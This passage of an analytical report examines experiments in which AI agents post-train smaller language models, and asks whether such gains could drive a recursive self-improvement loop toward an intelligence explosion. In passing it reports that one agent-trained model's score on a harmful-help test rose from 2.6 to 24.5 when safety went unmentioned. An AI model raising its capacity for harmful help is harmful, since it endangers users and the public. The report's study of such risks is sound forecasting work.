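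More time and compute also help. The newsletter highlearningrate (2026, *Locus, Copilot Workloads, Cloudflare Computer, GPT-Live*) relayed the company Intology's claim that its agent Locus led PostTrainBench and, at a larger scale, beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B. Locus runs many experiments in parallel over several days, but still trains a separate model for each benchmark. The newsletter advised readers to ask for held-out tasks and a full account of the compute, which is reasonable because Intology is reporting on its own product.

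### Why agents rarely change strategy

In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 recorded PostTrainBench runs to see what agents did when their plans stopped working, which average scores don't show. They defined a strategy as the training algorithm, the data source and the sequence of training stages. Other changes, such as adjusting the learning rate or fixing the data format, counted as carrying out the same strategy. Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%) from one training run to the next. Even on AIME 2025, where final scores were close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of transitions.

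The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code began by fine-tuning all the weights in 71.9% of cases, while Codex began by fine-tuning a small set of added weights in 89.5%. Only 900 of the 1,338 runs started any training, so Lim and colleagues' description of agents as reliable at carrying out a strategy seems too generous for the whole sample.

They then tested three possible reasons for the lack of changes, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent training a base model of 1.7 billion parameters on four GPUs for ten hours. The first was a lack of experience, so they gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each new checkpoint. With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model on three benchmarks, compared with 48.6% on its own. But it followed all 22 suggestions that fitted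 its current strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it. On HumanEval, it wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it.

More reasoning did not help much either. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agent's results did improve when a person told it to change strategy. Lim and colleagues copied a run at its midpoint, gave one copy that single instruction and let the other continue with the same time left. The instructed copy did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points.

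This is good evidence that the agent could carry out a different strategy and that switching would have improved the results in those runs. But the person also chose what to switch to, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent stayed with its strategy out of reluctance to change or because of its judgement about what would work. The average run also included fewer than four rounds of training, so an agent with a few hours left might reasonably prefer to keep improving a model that already worked.

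### RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents, each running a different frontier model, to build a general assistant, whereas an agent in PostTrainBench only has to make a model good at one thing. All ten started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning base model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. From 29 September 2026, each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster and $300 for its own model calls. The instructions named no benchmark but said that people would compare the finished models.

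Huang and colleagues then measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own instruct version:

progress = 100 × (score − base score) / (instruct score − base score).

If the base model scores 20 on a test and the instruct version scores 60, a model that scores 50 has made 75% progress. GPT-6 Astra trained the best model, which made median progress of 76% across 12 benchmarks. NVIDIA's instruct version ran with its reasoning switched off, so it was easier to match than the best performance NVIDIA could get from the same base.

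All ten agents produced a working assistant. They used similar recipes, starting with fine-tuning on public examples, and six added preference training. Using more compute did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

At a conference and online, people asked their own questions and compared anonymous answers. Their votes gave NVIDIA's version a rating of 1,182 and Astra's model 1,161, which means they would choose NVIDIA's answer about 53% of the time. Adjusting for length and formatting made the two level. This adjustment matters because the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Benchmark scores only partly predicted these preferences, and the model with the best score in competition mathematics came eighth out of ten.

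In a second stage, each agent received the conversations and votes involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large change in length. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only two points, and a model's change on benchmarks was unrelated to its change in rating. The instructions did not mention safety, and one model's score on a test of harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

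### Athanor

The best result so far, from October 2026, comes from Zhou and colleagues' system, Athanor. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and 104 hours to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The goal was one general model with the highest possible average score on six tasks. The agents could use public data and models they had trained, but could not call or download any other model.

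People still chose the six tasks, collected 447 public datasets, removed test questions from them and wrote starter code for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging models. Athanor's software ran the training jobs, scored the results and kept a record of everything. When an agent ran the starter code unchanged, the model scored 36.4, compared with about 16 for the base model.

The agents could see their scores on the six tasks, but did not know that Zhou and colleagues had a second set of questions testing the same abilities. The table compares the team's final model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the vendor's post-trained version. The base model averaged 15.9 on the first set and 9.2 on the hidden one.

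| Task | Visible set, agents' model | Visible set, vendor's | Hidden set, agents' model | Hidden set, vendor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 38.4 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 63.0 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Programming | 51.1 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 70.4 | 64.1 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 85.2 | 84.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Simulated household tasks | 95.6 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
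| Average | 67.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The averages differ too little to tell the models apart, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +2.6 points on the hidden set. More importantly, the gain held up on questions the agents had not been optimising for.

The agents' model tied because of the household tasks. The agents trained it on recorded expert solutions to such tasks, which a company building a general assistant has less reason to do. Without the household tasks, the agents' model would trail by 1.8 points on the visible set and 1.2 on the hidden one, or by about 4 points on both under the shorter answer limits that applied during the campaign.

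Zhou and colleagues mainly compare the agents' model with the instruct version, but the agents' model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Alibaba's reasoning version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, is arguably the fairer comparison. That version scored 80.5 on the visible set and 63.0 on the hidden one, 13 and 15 points ahead of the agents' model. The agents closed about 80% of the gap to it on the visible set and 72% on the hidden one.

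### What the agents recombined

The agents reached this level with four known methods, three of which were already in the starter code. The table follows the model that the team submitted. The scores in the table were measured during the campaign and differ slightly from the final measurement.

| Stage | What the agents did | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the base model on 300,000 to 600,000 public examples | 49.7 |
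| Reinforcement learning | Used GRPO with rewards from fixed rules | 61.7 |
| Merging | Averaged the weights of different agents' models and moved the result further from the base | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation | Had the merged model solve problems and trained it on its shortest correct answers | 66.1 |

The agents' own contribution was to choose the order, write the self-distillation programs and fix problems they found along the way. The best example is a fix by the agent that Zhou and colleagues call Agent 3. After fine-tuning, its model often repeated itself endlessly. The agent checked the answers cut off by the length limit and found that 238 of the 292 unfinished logic answers were loops. Reinforcement learning did not help at first because training used randomly sampled attempts, as usual, and the model rarely looped in those. But on five of the six tasks the evaluator always took the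 most probable token, which made the model loop constantly.

Agent 3 therefore changed the training so that a quarter of the attempts also chose the most probable token at each step. A looping attempt now earned zero, so whenever another attempt at the same problem did better, training made the loop less likely. On the agent's own validation questions, loops fell from 86 to 18, and the score on the next full evaluation was 57.3, up from 49.7. The other three agents copied the change within hours. This was competent research. The agent examined the failures, found the cause and tested a remedy, though the remedy was a small change to an existing method.

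In the merging stage, the agents extrapolated as well as averaged, scaling the merged model's task vector by 1.2 to 1.3. This moved the model 20% to 30% further from the base than training had, which raised the logic score and lowered the knowledge score somewhat.

For nearly the first 16 hours, the agents read one another's files but shared no models. Then the person running the campaign told them that only the best single submission would count, a rule missing from their instructions. One agent fetched another's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. The message contained no research advice, but it changed how the agents organised their work, so the result was not quite free of human steering.

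### What the last points cost

Zhou and colleagues put the total cost at about $11,800, of which $10,800 is the rental price of the GPUs and $1,074 is the agents' own model use. The cost of each additional point rose steeply.

| Progress on the visible tasks | Spending so far | Approximate cost per point in this stretch |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 to about 50 | $1,100 | $30 |
| From about 50 to about 60 | $2,400 | $130 |
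| From about 60 to 66.1 | $10,300 | $1,300 |

The gains slowed even per doubling of spending. Spending rose 2.2-fold for the ten points from 50 to 60, then 4.3-fold for the next six. The team reached 60 within the first day, and the last six points took the other three days.

If the agents had thought ten times as fast, the campaign would have taken almost as long. They spent only 15 of their roughly 416 working hours reasoning, and the GPUs were idle and waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. Choosing better experiments could have saved a lot, but only by using fewer GPU-hours for each improvement. This supports Erdil's view that compute would limit a feedback loop, at least for this kind of work.

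A narrow search probably explains much of the slowdown. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples, which made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. On the second day, Agent 3 noticed that the team depended on one collection and trained a new model on other data. It dropped that model, which stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62. No new training data entered the winning model's history in the last two days. The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. One noticed answers that looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

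This resembles what Lim and colleagues found, except that the later agents, given four days instead of ten hours, tried several training methods. The short time limit may therefore explain part of the earlier agents' failure to switch methods. The later agents still did not revisit their initial choice of data. Four different models might have searched more widely than four copies of one model, which share the same tendencies. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, so nobody yet knows how much the result would vary between runs.

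The agents handled noise well. Starting on the second day, they retested 23 of their best models, because a search that keeps the highest single score tends to pick models that scored well by chance. The first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of the models, and the average difference across all 23 was 0.4 points. The reported results therefore use repeated evaluations.

### RSI-Dojo

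The agents in these tests were general-purpose models. Gao and colleagues used the RSI-Dojo environments to train a model specifically to post-train others. They built the training data in five steps:

1. Collect datasets from recent research papers and an existing evaluation platform, which gave 547 candidate tasks.
2. Have an agent build a working evaluation for each one. This succeeded for 315 tasks.
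3. Drop tasks with unreliable scores, and tasks on which GPT-5-mini did not beat Qwen3-4B-Base by at least ten points. This left 281.
4. Have strong models attempt the tasks, with five hours for each attempt and extra written guidance about common mistakes.
5. Keep the attempts that avoided those mistakes and also improved the model being trained. Fine-tune a smaller model on these 324 sessions.

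The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80 and GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, scored 29.52. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 7.72 to 16.46. Its starting score was almost the same as the 7.53 that the base models get with no training.

The model mostly learned to avoid failures in post-training. Before this training, the 35-billion-parameter version completed a training run on only 15 of the 28 tasks and improved the base model on 11. Afterwards it completed one on all 28 and improved the base model on 26. It also got an improvement from 35% of its training runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5. Early gains often came from simple corrections, such as teaching a model to stop at the end of its answer.

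The model remained weak on the kinds of tasks its teachers had struggled with. It scored zero on competition mathematics in a shorter version of the benchmark. RSI-Dojo contains many hard mathematics tasks, but the teachers rarely improved a base model on them, so the filter in step 5 removed almost all of those attempts.

Gao and colleagues also made the test somewhat easier for every agent. They used the AutoTrainess workflows and downloaded in advance the datasets that successful agents had used in published runs, so part of the search for data was already done. This doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, which had the same help.

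### What the tests leave out

All of these experiments used small models, which made so much trial and error possible. In 104 hours, the Athanor agents ran 500 jobs and 255 full evaluations. At the pace Lambert's team managed on the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the same time would allow only about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, so an agent would have to get the settings nearly right the first time. The habit of launching a long run without checking how long it will take would waste a lot of compute at that size.

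The agents also had data written by stronger models. Zhou and colleagues banned calls to a teacher model, but the main collection in their agents' training data was reasoning that its publishers had distilled from a stronger model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher directly in ten of its runs, which the rules allowed. Alibaba made its own small models partly by distilling larger ones, so the comparison with Alibaba is fair in that respect. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill. These results show that agents can bring a small model close to a known level, but provide little evidence about whether they can take a frontier model beyond the best existing one.

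The agents in PostTrainBench and Athanor also had a score to raise, and the Athanor agents could see what the vendor's version had achieved, so they knew it was possible. Human teams do much of their work before they have such a target, when they decide which abilities matter and how to measure them. RSI Arena came closest to testing whether agents can do this, because it named no benchmark. In its second stage, changes in the models' test scores were unrelated to changes in their ratings.

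None of the agents improved itself. Opus 5.5 trained a 4-billion-parameter model that could not take over its work. Even a 9-billion-parameter model was nearly useless as a post-training agent before Gao and colleagues trained it for that purpose. Their specialised model comes closest to a loop, because it was post-trained and can post-train other models, but they acknowledge that they did not use it to train its successor. To complete one turn of the software feedback loop, an agent would have to post-train a base model at least as large as its own into a better researcher than itself. That would take far more compute than any of these experiments used, and a way to measure whether the new model was better at research.

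## Whether the gains compound and could sustain a loop

No AI agent has yet post-trained a model that could take over the agent's own job. If one does, and a developer hands all its software research to copies of that agent without adding chips, progress could speed up with each improvement, or slow down and stop. The outcome depends on how quickly good ideas run out, how much of the research needs chips, and how far one base model can improve.

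### What it means for gains to compound

People use "compound" to mean three things. Gains from different methods can stack, as when a better scaffold and more reinforcement learning together help more than either does alone. Gains can accumulate because each round starts from the best model so far. The Athanor agents worked this way when they merged their models and then trained the merged model further. Gains can also speed up research, because a better model finds the next improvement sooner.

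Gains create a feedback loop only if they speed up further research. Combining existing methods stops helping once a developer has used all the ones it knows. Building each improvement on the last can continue for longer, but human teams have always worked this way, and a better starting point doesn't by itself make the next round faster. The next round is often slower, because the easy improvements have already been made.

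There is much less evidence that the gains speed up research than that they stack or accumulate. The Hyperagents system became better at improving agents, but its scores soon flattened. For now, the case for a loop relies on a simple model of research, rough estimates of its parameters, and AI companies' reports about their own work.

### The condition for a loop

Forethought's analysis of the software feedback loop, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adapts a standard economic model of research. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems can do on the developer's chips. A doubles if the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or if the researchers improve by an equivalent amount. Let R be all the research done so far. With units chosen so that both start at 1,

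A = R^r,

where r is the returns to software research. If cumulative research doubles, efficiency rises 2.8-fold at r = 1.5 and 1.6-fold at r = 0.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the research done each month is proportional to A. To double A, the developer has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but a workforce that is twice as productive does it. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

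2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and at r = 1 the time stays the same.

The table applies the formula to a developer whose first doubling takes 4 months and whose base model has 16-fold headroom, or four doublings. The last row shows how long the same gain would take if the research workforce never became more productive.

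| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 3.2 months | 4 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 2.5 months | 4 months | 7.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2 months | 4 months | 9.8 months |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 12 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| Total with a constant workforce | 36 months | 60 months | 122 months |

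These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r or how much improvement is possible without pretraining. The 4 months is also an assumption. Eth and Davidson thought software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

The loop stops at a 16-fold gain whatever r is. Without that ceiling, each doubling at r = 1.5 would take less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. With the ceiling, a developer with r = 1.5 reaches the same 16-fold gain as one with r = 0.7, but 14 months sooner. Most of the debate about software feedback loops concerns whether r is above 1, but on a single base model the height of the ceiling matters at least as much.

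Progress would probably end more gradually than in the table, because improvements get harder to find near a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. In the example, this would lengthen the total time from 12 months to about 14 if r starts at 1.5, and from 26 to about 56 if it starts at 0.7. With low returns, the last doubling would take most of the time.

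### How much room one base model leaves

A headroom of 16 is hard to compare with the compute-equivalent gains that researchers usually estimate, because it measures research capacity instead of pretraining compute. Davidson and Houlden guess that doubling the effective compute used to train a model is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. Ho and Berg's central estimate is that reasoning models brought a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, with about a factor of three coming from training and the rest from longer answers. Under Davidson and Houlden's conversion, the factor of three is worth roughly a tenfold increase in copies, so a headroom of 16 would be a little more than developers got from their first round of reasoning training. The conversion is speculative, but it suggests that 16 is not absurdly large or small.

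Developers could make room for further gains without a new pretraining run. Khatri and colleagues found that better reinforcement learning recipes can raise the performance ceiling. Environments for skills that nobody has trained yet would allow gains that existing tasks can't provide. Mid-training can add newer or more specialised text. Faster inference would help even if the model's knowledge stayed the same, because a model that runs twice as fast on the same chips can do twice as much research.

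However, each of these sources has its own limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, and so can become at most twice as fast. It also describes "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because AI is improving only part of the system. Suppose a task takes 100 units of compute, and AI can improve only the part that uses 50 of them. Making that part 16 times as efficient reduces the total to about 53 units, and further work on it can't reduce the total below 50. Post-training on an old base model may well be limited in the same way.

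Some improvements need a new base model. A developer can't easily make an existing model much larger or change its architecture, and reinforcement learning does not teach broad knowledge of thousands of subjects. AI researchers could discover better pretraining methods during the loop, but the developer would not benefit from them until its next pretraining run. It would then keep only the loop's progress that carried over to the new model.

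In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated that if each generation is retrained from scratch, doubling the pace of progress takes about six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. But in a toy model that starts with 100-day training runs, retraining made the software intelligence explosion take about three times as long.

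How much a loop depends on methods that skip pretraining is determined by whether developers shorten their training runs before AI takes over the research. If they do, the loop has little need for these methods. If automation arrives suddenly, the methods matter a lot in the first year.

### The case for a loop on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson argue that r may already be above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the effort put into it has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared training efficiency with the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were also above 1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation (1.1), for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data (1.6), and for programs that solve logic problems (3.5). Only computer chess was below 1, at 0.8. These fields are all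 quite different from language models.

Davidson and Houlden started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step for an AI workforce on fixed chips.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training, scaffolds and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
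| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Some of the best ideas are gone before full automation | 1.2 |

They gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their final estimate of r, so progress is only slightly more likely than not to accelerate. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Even if r were below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because automation would give a large initial boost. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

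However, these estimates assume that developers can train new models from scratch. The starting figure measures how efficiently researchers could train a new image model, and the next adjustment assumes that developers use this efficiency to train a more capable one. A developer that keeps its old base model can't use either gain this way. Only the third row covers post-training and related methods, and Davidson and Houlden warn that returns from these methods may diminish strongly while the base model stays the same. For a loop without pretraining, r could therefore be well below 1.2.

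Even so, experiments with prompts, scaffolds and light fine-tuning use little compute, which gives such a loop one advantage. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

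### Whether growing compute did the work

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the historical data may overstate how much researchers contributed. If software had improved tenfold a year between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, the total gain would be about a million-fold. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few methods that help more as training compute grows.

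The main evidence comes from small experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale. If the trend holds at the scale of recent frontier models, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the older design. Nearly all of that gain comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The later ideas in the comparison added little.

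If Ho is right, developers made much of their software progress by buying more chips, which let them use the same few ideas to greater effect. That source of progress would disappear in a loop with fixed chips, and estimates of r that credit it to research would be too high. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let T be training compute and suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

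If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because the better methods need more compute than the developer has.

A good reply to this argument is that researchers may have found methods that help more at larger scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would look for methods that work better at the scale they had, as academic laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think that fast self-improvement could still be possible this way. Nobody knows how many such methods remain, and Ho doubts that there are many easy ones, because researchers would probably have found them by now.

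Ho also thinks better data might offer a way around the problem, since it need not depend on scale in the same way as better architectures. Building better reinforcement learning environments might therefore be enough to sustain a loop. He thinks better data was the main reason capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little. Overall, he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck and leans against an explosion, but he puts about a 15% chance on a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

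Better environments are probably the most promising way to sustain a loop without new pretraining runs, if AI systems can write and check enough of them. However, the model must still practise in them, which takes compute. A model that learns twice as much per attempt needs half the compute to learn a skill, but harder environments require longer attempts and more of them. Even if the supply of environments were automated, compute for reinforcement learning would still be a bottleneck.

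### Compute as the scarce input

The formula above assumes that research needs only AI labour, which is generous. AI researchers also need chips for experiments and for reinforcement learning. Suppose instead that the two inputs matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If A doubles while the chips stay the same, research effort rises only 1.41-fold, and each doubling takes

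2^(1/r − 1/2)

times as long as the last. Progress now accelerates only if r is above 2. In the worked example, a 16-fold gain would take 19 months instead of 12 at r = 1.5, and 54 instead of 26 at r = 0.7. Eth and Davidson make about the same correction, since they cut their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when compute stops growing.

Whether equal weights are right depends on which experiments matter. If better software lets the developer run each useful experiment with less compute, the same chips can run more of them every month, and the original formula is nearly correct. This works for questions that a small model can answer, but less well for full-scale experiments, because the developer's best model keeps using all the chips it can get. Davidson and Houlden reply that past growth in compute never increased the number of full-scale experiments either, because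 full scale grew too, and software still improved quickly.

Researchers' judgements suggest a moderate bottleneck. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down by 40%, much less than the square-root formula implies. But a separate survey asked five researchers how much faster AI progress would be if a company replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their average answer was only about a fivefold increase in speed from 900 times as much labour.

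The problem may be worse for reinforcement learning on an existing base. Ord estimates that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A more efficient method reduces the compute needed for every gain or yields a larger gain from each tenfold increase, but every run still needs many long attempts by the full-sized model. The cost of each point also rose steeply in the Athanor campaign, driven by GPU time rather than thinking.

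There are signs that AI companies are already making this trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. They also quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that internal coding inference had increased its share of research compute 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. A company can give its agents more compute without taking chips from experiments while its total compute is growing, but not in a loop with fixed chips.

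### Too many similar researchers

Nathan Lambert thinks AI will become central to AI development without causing a fast takeoff. His Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* gives three reasons. AI can automate narrow research, such as lowering one error score, more easily than it can combine many improvements in one model. Each added agent helps less than the one before. And people will keep deciding who gets expensive compute, because no company is likely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

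He illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share s of a job can run in parallel on n workers, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/n).

If agents can do 90% of a research project in parallel, ten agents would finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times, and 10,000 agents just under 10 times. The remaining 10%, such as waiting for a long training run or deciding what its result means, limits the speedup. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas, as the four Athanor agents did when they chose their training data.

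Davidson and Houlden include a milder version of this effect. They estimate that doubling the AI workforce makes research only about 1.23 times as fast, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work and partly because they need compute. In their model, each doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. In the worked example, with r already adjusted for fixed compute, the 16-fold gain would take about 14 months at r = 1.5 and 18 months at r = 0.7. Diminishing returns to extra workers therefore make r matter less over a few doublings, because they slow an explosion and make a fizzle more gradual.

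An experiment by METR supports Lambert more directly. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. One explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then have no good way of finding the harder ones. The experiment covers a single task on a small model, and better agents might make more progress before stalling.

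Lambert's argument is strongest for the next few years, when people will still supervise most of the work. It is weaker for a future in which AI can do everything the best researchers do, which is what the loop condition assumes. If such systems had good judgement about what to try, much of the friction would go away, but the limits on compute and experiment length would remain. Lambert expects progress to continue, but to look more linear than exponential. Even linear progress would eventually exhaust the improvements available from a base model.

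### How short each turn can be

In the simple model, software efficiency becomes infinite only because the doublings get shorter without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that this kind of explosion is impossible unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that such an explosion is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

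For example, suppose each turn takes one month, and the first turn doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After six months, efficiency has risen about two million-fold. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency is still finite on every date because the developer completes only one turn a month.

Post-training makes turns of the loop much shorter than pretraining does, but not arbitrarily short. Cursor's five-hour updates each bring only a small gain. Its larger upgrade to Composer 2.5 took about two months, as long as the fourth doubling in the worked example at r = 1.5. If each doubling needed an upgrade of that kind, the generation time would start to limit the loop just as the loop reached the headroom. Shorter reinforcement learning runs would help. Better algorithms could shorten them, as could more chips per run, but a developer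 with a fixed stock of chips would have to take them from other work.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### What the companies' own figures imply

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the company's April 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

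These figures don't measure how much faster research has become. If writing code took 30% of an engineer's time, writing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.36 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

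Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test whether a loop is already accelerating. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency grows when research effort grows, which is r
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency grows

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. Here r is set at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

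Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave researchers little clear benefit. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9%. Even this estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, is below the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

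If Ho's guess of tenfold software progress a year is right and research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 9% to about 7%. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the fourfold gain | Research productivity per index point |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 16 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 9% |
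| All of it came in the last 8 points | 19% |
| It applies only to labour, which is a third of research costs; spread over 16 points | 3% |
| It applies only to labour, and all of it came in the last 8 points | 6% |

The third and fourth rows are more realistic than the first two because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, labour is only part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If so, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Both rows are below even the lower threshold, though the fourth is close to it. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding inference suggests that research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If software efficiency has not sped up to match, r is lower than these calculations assume and the threshold is higher.

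The calculation also covers a broader loop than one that skips pretraining. Claude's 16-point gain may come partly from new base models and larger training runs, and the relation between effective compute and the index is based mostly on models trained from scratch. With a single base model, each software improvement would probably add fewer points, because part of the benefit would have to wait for the next pretraining run. The threshold for a loop that never pretrains is therefore probably higher than 15%, and the companies have published nothing that would let outsiders estimate it.
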